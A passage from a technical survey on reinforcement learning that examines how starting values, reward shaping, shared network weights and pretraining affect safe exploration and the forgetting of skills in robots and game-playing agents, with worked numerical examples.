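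Researchers now measure the distance in a neural network's internal representation instead. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, a 2026 paper on humanoid robots for shops, compares states in the representation that the robot's policy uses to choose actions. A large distance should mean the policy is likely to handle the state badly. The paper sets its thresholds from recorded data, as García and Fernández did, but sorts states into three bands instead of two.

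*DistAL* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with a reward that penalizes the robot at every step according to how far the current camera image is from the ten most similar training images. The reward also includes a large penalty for failing the task, because a robot rewarded only for staying near familiar images could score well without finishing the task.

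## Starting values in a table

Initializing a Q-table is easy, as García and Fernández suggest. A designer who knows that stepping off a certain ledge gives a reward of −100 can write −100 in the entry for that action in that cell. The change takes effect immediately, needs no training data and doesn't change any other entry. A 20-by-20 grid with four actions per cell has 1,600 entries, and a short program can fill them all from a formula, a teacher's records or another agent's table.

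A designer can also easily track which entries are based on experience. A second table of the same size can count how often the agent has taken each action in each state. Where the count is 0, the Q-value is still the designer's starting value. Like the distance threshold in PI-SRL, the count measures familiarity, not danger, so an untried action has a count of 0 whether it leads to a short cut or a fall.

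### How a starting value fades

Each Q-learning update gives the old estimate a weight of 1 − η, where η is the step size (many papers call it the learning rate and write α). If the fresh estimate is the same number *y* every time, then after *n* updates the entry is

$$Q_n = (1-\eta)^n\,Q_0 + \big(1-(1-\eta)^n\big)\,y.$$

With η = 0.1, the starting value Q₀ still has a weight of 35 per cent after ten updates and just under 10 per cent after 22. An entry that the agent never updates keeps its starting value.

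The step size therefore determines how much weight the designer's starting value keeps. If η is 1/*n* at the *n*th update, the first update has a step size of 1 and erases the starting value. If η is 1/(*n* + *m*), the starting value has a weight of *m*/(*n* + *m*) after *n* updates, as if it were the average of *m* earlier observations. A designer who is fairly sure of an entry could choose *m* = 10, and the agent's own experience would outweigh the starting value from the eleventh visit on.

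Fading helps when the advice is partly wrong. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006) simulated a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They gave states near the cheese slightly higher starting values, ignoring the walls, so some of the advice led into dead ends. The mouse still learned much faster, because the bad advice faded as it gained experience. When they instead put the distance to the cheese into the reward, the advice never faded, and after a few trials the mouse rarely turned back out of a dead end.

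The formula assumes a constant fresh estimate, but in Q-learning the fresh estimate includes the highest entry in the next state, which may be an untested starting value. For example, suppose a designer sets every entry to 10 and the agent watches a teacher walk along a cliff path 100 times, with a reward of 0 per step and γ = 0.9. The teacher never steps off, so the entries for stepping off stay at 10. In each new cell the teacher reaches, the highest entry is the 10 for stepping off, so the entry for walking to that cell settles at 0.9 × 10 = 9. That entry has been updated 100 times, but its value comes entirely from a guess about falling. A low starting value doesn't spread this way, because it no longer affects the maximum once another action in the same state has a higher value.

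### Why a careful agent loses the convergence guarantee

Q-learning's guarantee of reaching the correct values, which Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992, holds whatever numbers the table starts with. For a finite table with bounded rewards and γ below 1, it requires not only infinitely many tries of every action in every state but also step sizes for each entry that satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\eta_n = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\eta_n^2 < \infty.$$

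The first sum ensures that the updates can overcome any starting value, however wrong. The second ensures that the steps become small enough for random variation in the rewards to average out. A step size of 1/*n* meets both conditions. A constant 0.1 fails the second, so starting values fade but the estimates keep fluctuating. If every action always has the same result, there is nothing to average, and *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) uses a step size of 1.

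An agent beside a cliff can try every action infinitely often only by stepping off infinitely often. This is possible in a simulator, but a careful agent on a real machine will avoid certain actions or whole regions. The theorem then no longer applies, and the actions the agent never tries keep their starting values permanently.

This does less harm if those values are low. A refused action never determines the maximum as long as its entry is lower than that of the best permitted action in the same state. The rest of the table can then converge to the values of the best policy that avoids the refused actions. If the refused actions have high entries, they permanently raise the estimates for nearby states, as in the cliff example. A designer who forbids an action should therefore also lower its entry or leave it out of the maximum.

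### Advice in the form of a reward

Instead of changing the starting values, a designer can pay the agent small extra rewards for progress, a technique known as reward shaping. Careless shaping can change which policy is best, for example by paying a robot each time it approaches the goal without charging it for moving away, so that it goes back and forth for ever. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form. The designer gives each state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

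$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent that gains reward by moving to a state of higher potential loses that reward when it moves back, so going in circles earns nothing extra and the best policy stays the same.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer can get exactly the same effect by adding Φ(*s*) to every starting value in state *s*. Take a "shaped" agent with starting values Q₀(*s*,*a*) and the extra rewards, and a "preset" agent with starting values Q₀(*s*,*a*) + Φ(*s*) and no extra rewards. Both have the same experiences and step sizes. Let Δ(*s*,*a*) be the total change in an entry so far, which is 0 for both at the start. In the next update, the shaped agent moves its entry by η times

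$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_b\big[Q_0(s',b)+\Delta(s',b)\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta(s,a),$$

and the preset agent moves its entry by η times

$$r + \gamma\max_b\big[Q_0(s',b)+\Phi(s')+\Delta(s',b)\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a).$$

Φ(*s′*) is the same for every action *b*, so it can come out of the maximum as γΦ(*s′*), which makes the two expressions equal. The changes are therefore equal after the first update, and by the same argument after every later one.

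The two tables always differ by Φ(*s*) for every action in state *s*, so any policy that depends only on the gaps between a state's Q-values, such as a greedy, epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann policy, is the same for both. The result also holds for Sarsa. It does not hold if the designer changes the potentials during learning. The potential must also be 0 in any state that ends an episode, since otherwise the extra rewards could change the best policy.

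This second restriction matters for dangerous tasks because a crash usually ends the episode, so the designer can't give the crash a low potential. A potential also can't single out the fatal action in the state just before the crash, because it raises or lowers the values of all the actions there by the same amount. If all its entries are equal, an agent at the edge of a cliff is as likely to step off as to step back. If the designer knows that stepping off is fatal, writing −100 directly in the entry for that action gives the agent a warning that potential-based shaping can't.

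### When a starting value counts as high

A starting value of 0 can make an agent adventurous in one task and timid in another. To see why, suppose every entry starts at Q₀ and every ordinary step brings a reward of *r*. The first time the agent takes an action, its fresh estimate is *r* + γQ₀. This is lower than Q₀ whenever

$$Q_0 > \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

When starting values are above this threshold, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it systematically tries new ones. Below the threshold, tried actions look better, and the agent repeats them. Matignon and colleagues call this "moving round in circles" and report no experiments with it because the mouse took too long to find the cheese. Exactly at the threshold, tried and untried actions look the same, and the agent chooses at random.

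Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that starting values that don't match this threshold can make even perfect advice useless. They set the potential of each cell in a 25-by-25 grid to its true value under the best policy, so every correct move brings a shaped reward of 0 and every wrong move a negative one. With starting values of 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to stabilize. With starting values of 1 or −1, it failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps. At 1, even a correct move lowered that move's entry in the table, so the agent kept trying the alternatives. At −1, a wrong move could raise its own entry, and the agent then repeated the mistake.

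They remedy this by shifting all the potentials, except those of final states, by a constant that compensates for the starting values and the ordinary reward. In a second grid experiment, with a reward only at the goal, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. The agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting value.

The shift has a side effect that could be dangerous in other tasks. With a reward of −1 per step, starting values of 0 and γ = 0.95, it lowers every ordinary potential by 20. Final states stay at 0, so any move that ends the episode earns 20 extra. Some of Müller and Kudenko's agents got stuck going back to places where an earlier episode had run out of time. If a crash ended the episode with a penalty of 10, the first crash would look like a gain of about 10, leaving aside the original potential. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shift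 has the same effect as starting every entry about 20 lower, so a penalty of 10 would be better than the agent expected. The agent would eventually correct the error, but only after more crashes or after finding something better.

### From exponential to polynomial search

The threshold also explains a large difference in how long an agent needs to find a goal for the first time. Picture 20 rooms in a row, with the goal in the last. The first room has only a door leading forward. Each later room also has a door that sends the agent back to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and its table starts at 0. Until it reaches the goal, every update replaces 0 with 0, so it learns nothing about which doors it has tried and wanders at random. For *n* rooms, it needs an average of

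$$3\cdot 2^{\,n-2} - 2$$

moves, or 786,430 for 20 rooms. Each additional room roughly doubles the number. By comparison, an agent that tried each backward door once and otherwise walked forward would need at most 208 moves.

Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that either of two simple changes avoids this exponential growth, although earlier researchers had concluded that Q-learning needs extra mechanisms to do so. The first keeps the starting values at 0 but gives the agent a reward of −1 for every action. The second keeps the original reward and starts every entry at 1. Both put the starting values above the threshold, so an action becomes less attractive as soon as the agent has tried it. The number of moves before the agent first reaches the goal then grows at most in proportion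 to *n*³, where *n* is the number of states, if actions always have the same result and no two actions in a state lead to the same place.

Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* shows that no other algorithm that begins without knowledge of the environment can improve on *n*³ in the worst case. An agent that also builds a map can do much better in some environments, because it can take the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces the growth from *n*³ to *n*².

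These proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible. The agent no longer needs exponentially many steps because it hurries to try whatever it hasn't tried. If some of those untried actions were dangerous, it would take them just as readily.

Penalizing each action can also make falling into a trap the best policy. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) considers robots near steep slopes or staircases, for which reaching the goal at all often matters more than reaching it quickly. With a penalty of 1 per action and no discounting, a delivery 20 steps away has a return of −20, while falling down a staircase two steps away has a return of −2 if the fall ends the episode. The designer has to add an extra penalty of more than 18 for the fall, or the best policy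 will be to fall. Raising the starting values instead of penalizing actions leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't make the search for that policy any safer.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starts

An optimistic starting value is higher than the true value, and a pessimistic one is lower. Optimistic values would lead the delivery robot to try the short cut its teacher never drove, but they also make an agent beside a cliff step off the edge.

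It may have to step off more than once, because a high starting value takes time to fade. Suppose the safe action in a cell is worth 5, a fall costs 100 and ends the episode, and η = 0.1. After *n* falls, an entry that started at Q₀ equals

$$-100 + (Q_0 + 100)\times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

If Q₀ is 20, the entry is still 8 after one fall, so a greedy agent falls a second time before it prefers the safe action. If Q₀ is 100, it falls seven times. Table entries are separate, so the agent has to repeat this in every cell it visits along the edge. Over ten such cells, it would fall 20 times if Q₀ is 20 and 70 times if Q₀ is 100. A step size of 1 reduces this to one fall per cell, but then a single unlucky result can erase everything the agent has learned about an action.

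Starting every entry at −200 would prevent most of these falls, because once the agent has found a safe action in a cell, it greedily repeats it. But unless a teacher has already raised the entry for a safe action, the agent's first action in each cell would still be random, since all the entries start equal. The delivery robot would also not try its short cut.

A cautious learning rule doesn't avoid the conflict either. Heger's Q̂-learning, which Koenig also analyses, assumes that every action will have its worst possible result. Its updates can only lower an entry, so an entry that starts too low can never be corrected. The method therefore requires optimistic starting values, which make the agent take every untried action it comes across.

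Optimism does not even guarantee that the agent will find the better action. Suppose the short cut earns 12 on 90% of runs and −8 on the rest, averaging 10. With a starting value of 20 and η = 0.5, a good first run lowers the estimate to 16, and a bad second run lowers it to 4. The familiar route is worth 5, so a greedy robot never takes the short cut again. Koenig describes this problem, which Kaelbling calls "sticking", and notes that it requires some continued exploration.

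Greedy optimism can also fail when the agent doesn't see every reward. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent in a corridor can collect a small coin or a large one, but it sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. A real robot might have a similar problem if only a slow inspection could reveal wear on its joints. It would learn that inspections take time, stop making them, and then have no evidence of the damage.

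One compromise is to be only as optimistic as the data allow. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this approach to recordings of demonstrators who could see something the learner can't. In one grid world, a strong wind can blow the agent into lava. An adventurous demonstrator took the risky route but moved only when the air was still, and the recordings don't include the wind. A table filled from these recordings would give the risky route a high value, although the learner can't tell when it is safe. Visit counts wouldn't help, because the demonstrator had often been there.

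Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on each state's true value and use it as the potential. For each action, they weight the recorded return by how often the demonstrator chose that action, and assume the best conceivable return for the remaining visits. If the demonstrator took an action on 30 per cent of visits with a recorded return of 4, and the best conceivable return is 10, the action's limit is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2. The state's limit is the highest of its actions' limits. With several sets of recordings, they calculate a limit for the state from each set and use the lowest.

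In three grids with lava, an agent with these potentials lost less reward while learning than agents whose potentials came directly from the recordings, and it learned the best policy. Li and colleagues measured lost reward, not how often the agent touched the lava, so the experiment does not show how safe the learning was. Their method also assumes the best conceivable return for any state that appears in none of the recordings, so its estimates are most optimistic where the agent has the least protection.

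A table's entries are independent, so a designer can mix the two approaches by setting high values for harmless untried actions and low values for those that might be fatal. This is much harder in a neural network, because its estimates share parameters. But even with a table, the designer has to know which untried actions are harmless, and can't learn that from demonstrations.

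## Starting values in a neural network or other approximator

A neural network computes all its value estimates from shared weights, so a designer can't set one estimate on its own, as they could in a table. To give stepping off a particular ledge a value of −100, the designer has to adjust the weights until the network outputs roughly that number, which also changes estimates the designer never looked at.

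### Fitting instead of writing

Linear function approximation, the simplest example, describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them. Suppose there are two features, with weights 4 and 2. State A has features (1, 0) and state B has features (1, 1), so their estimated values are 4 and 4 + 2 = 6.

The agent now visits A and finds evidence that its value is 0. The usual update changes each weight by the product of the step size, the error and that weight's feature. With a step size of 0.5 and an error of 0 − 4 = −4, the first weight falls by 2 and the second stays the same. This lowers A's value from 4 to 2 and B's from 6 to 4, although the agent never visited B. In a table, the same update would lower A's value to 2 but leave B's at 6.

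In general, an update at A changes the estimate for B by

$$\Delta V(B) = \eta\,\delta\;\phi(A)\cdot\phi(B),$$

where η is the step size, δ is the error at A, and the last part multiplies the matching features of the two states and adds up the results. Here that gives 0.5 × (−4) × 1 = −2. The same rule holds approximately for small updates to a neural network, if one replaces the features with the amounts by which each weight affects the output. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) uses the term interference for excessive influence of this kind, and treats the question of how much a network should have as an open problem.

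Sharing parameters between states can prevent accidents. If A and B are neighbouring cells along a cliff edge, one fall at A also lowers the estimate for B, whereas an agent with a table may have to fall at both. But if B is a safe bridge that resembles the edge, the agent will learn to avoid the bridge.

A designer could make A worth −100 and keep B at 6 by setting the weights by hand to −100 and 106. A third state C, with features (0, 1), would then rise in value from 2 to 106, and the agent would head straight for it. Two weights can fix the values of two states, which then determine the values of all the others. A deep network has enough weights to match a very long list of examples, but it still gives a value to every state not on the list.

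Sharing weights between states can also turn a small error into a very large one. Suppose there is a single weight *w*, state A has feature 1 and state B has feature 2, so the estimated value of B is always twice that of A. The teacher's data contain many moves from A to B, with a reward of 0, but nothing about what happens after B. With γ = 0.9, the fresh estimate for A is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*. This is higher than *w*, so the update raises *w*, which also raises B and therefore the next fresh estimate for A. With a step size of 0.1, *w* grows by 8 per cent per update, and a starting value of 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. In a table with the same starting values, B would stay at 2 and A would settle at 1.8.

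In deep networks, interference can change what the agent does in many states at once. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured this in DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, on Atari video games. After a single update, the action with the highest estimate changed in about 10 per cent of states. These changes caused so much exploration that the agent could do without random actions. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in the values and the policy then cause further changes in each other. So setting ε to 0 on a real machine does not stop it from trying new actions unless the operator also stops the learning.

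### From separate entries to shared weights

Tables and deep networks are the two ends of a scale:

| Representation | How prior knowledge goes in | Can the agent tell that a state is new? |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The designer writes an entry | Yes, its visit count is 0 |
| Stored cases | The teacher's action becomes a new case | Yes, if the distance measure suits the task |
| Radial basis functions | The teacher's action adds a local unit | Yes, no unit is close |
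| Linear features | An algorithm fits the weights to examples | Partly, by comparing features with the data |
| Deep network | Training on many examples | Not from its ordinary output |

A radial basis function is a unit that responds strongly to states near its centre and hardly at all to distant ones. In the common bell-shaped version, the response falls to 61 per cent of its maximum one width from the centre and to about 1 per cent at three widths. Adjusting a unit therefore changes the estimates mainly for nearby states. García and Fernández describe a robot that Hailu and Sommer built with such units in 1998. It started with none. Whenever its state lay outside the width of every existing unit, it asked the teacher what to do and added a unit there. Each new unit both stored what the robot had learned and extended its record of which states it knew, as each new case does in PI-SRL's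 case base.

Local storage takes a lot of memory and data when a state consists of many numbers. If a state has 12 numbers and a designer divides each into ten ranges, a table needs a trillion cells per action. Stored cases and local units avoid storing empty cells, but they still need examples throughout the region where the agent operates. Shared weights need far fewer examples because each example also changes the estimates for other states. For the same reason, they produce estimates for states where there is no evidence.

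With linear features, a designer can at least see some of what the data cannot correct. Suppose the data contain only state A from the first example. The second feature is 0 throughout, so the data never change its weight. B's original value was 6. The data can correct the 4 that comes from the first weight, but the other 2 comes from the second weight's starting value and stays. In a deep network, every output depends on many layers of weights, most of which training has changed, so a designer cannot separate the learned part from the starting part this easily.

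### Why a high starting value does not last

Optimistic starting values, which are easy to set in a table, are a good test of how well a network keeps what a designer puts in. A designer can easily make every estimate high at the start by raising the bias, a constant that the final layer adds to its output. It is harder to keep the estimates high for actions the agent has not tried.

In *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with ten small networks whose final biases they set to 3. They trained all ten on the same few data points. Away from those points, the outputs no longer stayed near 3 and differed greatly between networks. Training on familiar actions had unpredictably changed the starting values of unfamiliar ones.

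Their remedy is to store the optimism outside the network. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, *N*(*s*,*a*), and adds a bonus to the network's estimate:

$$Q^{+}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^{M}}.$$

With *C* = 10 and *M* = 2, an untried action gets a bonus of 10, no matter how the network generalizes. The bonus falls to 2.5 after one try and to 0.1 after nine. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose its actions and to calculate the value of the next state in its updates, so untried actions also raise the value of earlier actions that lead to them.

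Rashid and colleagues tested this on three tasks with rare rewards. On a chain of 100 states, setting the final bias to 1 helped a standard agent a good deal, though the count-based agent did better. In a maze that the agent saw as an image, the bias had very little effect, and of the main competitors, only the count-based agent reached the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, a trap-filled video game in which the player has to find keys and treasure, the count-based agent reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than the others.

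For a dangerous task, a designer could use the same formula with a minus sign, so that untried actions look bad until someone has shown them to be safe. With either sign, the designer would decide how the agent values untried actions, instead of leaving it to how the network happens to generalize.

It would depend on the counts instead, which are also hard to keep. An agent that sees camera images almost never sees the same image twice, so it has to count groups of similar states. Rashid and colleagues grouped states by hashing (converting each image to a short code) or by shrinking the image. If a dangerous state falls into the same group as a safe one, the agent will count the dangerous state as familiar.

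A network can estimate the counts too, but the estimates again depend on how the network generalizes to new states. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a network on random labels of +1 and −1, one for each visit. The square of the average of *n* such labels is about 1/*n*, so the network's output indicates how often the agent has been in a state. But for a state very different from all the training states, the output tends to be close to 0, which would mean that the agent had been there a huge number of times. The method therefore adds the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that a new state starts with a novelty of about 1. This assumes that the trained network's output is in fact close to 0 for such states.

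### Skills that disappear before the agent needs them

A pretrained network can also lose what it has learned. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the states of a task into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. A pretrained agent may be good at the far states. But while it practises on the close ones, the updates also change its behaviour in the far ones, and it gets no experience there to correct the damage.

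The paper distinguishes two situations in which this happens. In a state coverage gap, the agent has learned the part of the task far from the start but not the part near it. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has copied a teacher for the whole task, but small errors keep it from getting far, so it practises almost entirely near the start.

One of their simplest examples has only two parameters. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes a single number *o*, which is −*c* on the way out and *c* on the way back, and it steps right with probability

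$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,o+b)}}.$$

The agent already knows how to walk home and now has to learn the way out. If *c* = 0.1, the two observations are nearly the same, so training mostly changes *b*, which has the same effect in both directions. Suppose the agent starts from *w* = *b* = 0 and trains on the way home until it steps left 98 per cent of the time, then trains on the way out until it steps right 98 per cent of the time. Its probability of stepping left on the way home will have fallen to about 2 per cent. If *c* = 1, that probability stays at 98 per cent, because the changes to *w* and *b* cancel out on the way home. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise found more forgetting at lower values of *c* in their experiments. A longer walk to the apple also increased forgetting, because the agent spent more time practising before it first needed to go home.

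They then tested larger networks on three tasks. One was NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game with a new layout in every run. The agent started from a network trained by behavioural cloning on 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. This network scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so it did not use most of what it had copied about deeper levels. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its score fell and did not recover.

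The agent did much better when it also had to stay close to its original policy. One method, kickstarting, penalizes it for differing from the pretrained policy in the states it currently visits. This raised the score to over 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network. Another method keeps practising the teacher's behaviour on recorded states, and it also beat the old record. A third, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old skill:

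$$L = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i^{*}-\theta_i)^2.$$

Here θ\* are the pretrained weights, θ are the current ones, and *F* measures how much each weight affects the pretrained policy. This method performed poorly in NetHack.

The best method for preserving a skill depends on which states the agent visits. NetHack's Sokoban branch is a set of puzzle levels that give no immediate reward but provide equipment for later. Kickstarting had trouble preserving the agent's skill at these levels because the agent did not reach them early in training. Training on the recorded games preserved it better.

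In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to play from Room 7 onwards, then had to play from the beginning. By the time it reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, its success rate there had dropped considerably and never fully recovered. When the agent practiced on recorded states, its success rate stayed about the same.

In the third task, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one run. It already knew the last two stages. With ordinary training it did no better than if it had started from nothing, but with training that included recorded practice it completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time. When pushing around the wall was examined more closely, success had fallen to zero after 100,000 steps, even though the network still gave a high probability to the right action in some states.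 A skill that needs a long series of correct actions can fail completely when the agent has forgotten only some of them.

Wołczyk and colleagues measured points and success rates, but the same mechanism would be dangerous in the helicopter from the earlier example. Suppose its teacher did demonstrate how to recover from a gust, and the network learned it. If the helicopter then practises for weeks in calm weather, it gets no rewards or penalties for its behaviour in gusts. Its score can improve while its ability to recover from a gust decays, and a test flight in calm weather wouldn't reveal the loss.

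### Larger models, smaller updates

More recent experiments are more encouraging for large models, at least under certain conditions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models and a robot model on new tasks, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised learning from examples. Both methods performed similarly on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from actions it already takes fairly often, so its policy tends to move only as far as the new task requires. The distance between the old and new policies, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test and 71 per cent in language models. Supervised learning on the correct labels closest to the starting policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement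 learning. The distance the policy moves therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the type of training does.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained large vision-language-action models on one simulated task after another without any special protection against forgetting. Success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points. Besides a large model and reinforcement learning, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the correction they used would have about 260,000 adjustable numbers, against 16.8 million in the layer itself. They then removed each of the three ingredients in turn:

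| Version | Success on the trained tasks (%) | Fall on earlier tasks (points) | Success on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised learning instead | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network instead | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The small network's fall of 11.4 points looks mild only because it could not fall much further. Before this training, it had succeeded about 67 per cent of the time.

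Hu and colleagues explain why size helps using the same product that determined how much an update at A changed B. In a space with billions of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so their product is near 0 and an update for one task barely affects another. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured interference of 0.02 between new tasks and pretrained skills in the large model, and 0.16 in the small one. Wołczyk and colleagues had found that forgetting persisted at every network size they tested, but they did not test models with more than a billion parameters or methods such as LoRA.

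A pretrained robot model can forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a pretrained model five tasks on a real robot arm, one after another, by supervised learning from demonstrations. Models that learned only one task each scored an average of 86.9 out of 100. The model that learned all five in turn averaged 31.4 and scored 0 on the second task. When training also replayed old demonstrations, the average was 97.2. Storing 2 per cent of the demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, but the model had to be trained on them often. When only 5 per cent of the training batches came from old tasks, it again forgot a good deal.

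Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests make models look more robust than they are. The simulated tasks resemble one another, and the models may have seen them in pretraining. Some experiments also set the scale of the robot's movements using data from tasks it had not yet learned. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), one of the studies they criticize, found that large pretrained models needed only a very small store of old data. Zhu and colleagues' real-robot result does not directly contradict Hu and colleagues, because it came from supervised learning, which also caused severe forgetting in the simulated experiment. A real-robot test of the full combination, with reinforcement learning and LoRA, would be more informative.

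LoRA alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites cases in which language models forgot about as much with it as without it. The paper also notes that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can remove its safety guardrails, which is a more serious loss than points in a game.

Many systems therefore still need an explicit constraint to keep them close to their old behaviour. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites VPT, an agent that learned from videos of people playing. When its developers removed the penalty for departing from the pretrained policy, training made some progress and then collapsed.

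An agent can also rehearse in a world model, a learned simulator of its environment. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), an agent that did this kept more of its first skill than one that copied recordings of its own successes. The copying agent scored 0.68, and the rehearsing agent scored 0.13 higher. An early version of the copying program paired each state with the action from the neighbouring step, which destroyed the skills that copying was meant to preserve.

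### Losing good actions without shared weights

A pretrained policy can almost stop choosing its best action even when nothing is shared between states. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* for a single situation, such as a language model answering one question, where each possible response has its own parameter. The starting policy produces the best response at least once in six tries on average. During training, the average reward rises at every step, yet the probability of the best response can fall almost to zero before it recovers.

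This is possible because probabilities must add up to 1. In the basic policy-gradient method, the push on each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17 per cent, the second best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50 per cent, and 33 useless ones have a probability of 1 per cent each. The average reward is 0.62. The best response gets a push of 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.065, while the second best gets 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 because the agent tries it much more often. The average reward rises, but the second-best response gains so much probability that the best one becomes less likely. The drop is small in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the agent needs exponentially many steps to recover.

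Q-values in a table do not have this problem, but a table of action probabilities does.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not prevent the collapse in their example. The penalty has to be weak for the agent to come close to the best reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues instead penalize distance from a recent version of the policy and regularly replace that version with the latest one. The agent can then make small changes in each round and still improve over many rounds. In a risky setting, however, many small changes can take the agent far from the policy that engineers originally tested.

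### The remark of 2015, eleven years on

Engineers now routinely start reinforcement learning from networks with billions of weights, and the starting knowledge usually helps. García and Fernández's claim that a representation more complex than a table may be "very difficult or impossible" to initialize therefore no longer holds in general. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to play NetHack by choosing among 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring or fighting. When the models first learned from 1,024 games played by a stronger model, they scored about 51 per cent higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, though they improved less during it.

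The remark still fairly describes the narrower task of adding a single fact, such as that a certain ledge is fatal. To add it to a network, the designer needs examples of the ledge, more examples to keep other estimates from changing, and tests for side effects. Rashid and colleagues avoided the problem by storing such knowledge outside the network, and a designer could do the same with a list of forbidden actions.

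It is now usually harder to keep prior knowledge in a network, and to know which states it covers, than to put it there. These two problems make each other worse. A designer can keep the training data and measure how far each new state is from them, as modern versions of the distance threshold do. But this measures what the network once learned, not what it still knows. After weeks of training on calm flights, the helicopter may have forgotten how to recover from a gust that the teacher demonstrated. The gust is still in the data, so the check would classify it as familiar, and the helicopter would rely on that recovery.

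## What goes wrong when a pretrained agent starts learning online

The helicopter in the last example would lose its skill over weeks of calm flying, but a pretrained agent can also become much worse almost as soon as live learning begins. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pretrained simulated robot arms on recordings of kitchen chores and then let them learn from live experience alone. With two widely used algorithms, the success rate fell almost to zero when live learning began and did not recover.

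García and Fernández warned about exploration that reaches unknown states. When a pretrained agent starts learning online, the trouble can begin in states it already handles well, because the first updates replace good actions with worse ones. The worse actions may then take the agent into unknown states.

In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed dataset and then learns live. Zhou and colleagues call a drop in performance when live learning begins "unlearning", and use "forgetting" only for damage so severe that the agent can hardly recover.

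### When the critic overrates an untried action

A critic trained offline can overestimate the value of actions missing from its data. Each online update makes the actions with higher estimates more likely, so the policy shifts toward the actions the critic overestimates most.

Suppose a good policy takes an action worth 10, and the critic estimates this correctly. Ten untried actions are each worth 4, and the critic's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 10.2, so the policy will often move to an action worth 4, even though the critic's errors average zero.

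Offline algorithms limit the agent's use of overrated actions by penalizing departures from the data or lowering the value estimates for unfamiliar actions. These restrictions also hold back improvement, so engineers often loosen them when live learning begins. The agent then tries an overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate, and the policy may move to the next overrated action. Repeating this corrects the estimates, but on a real machine each correction requires the agent to physically try the action.

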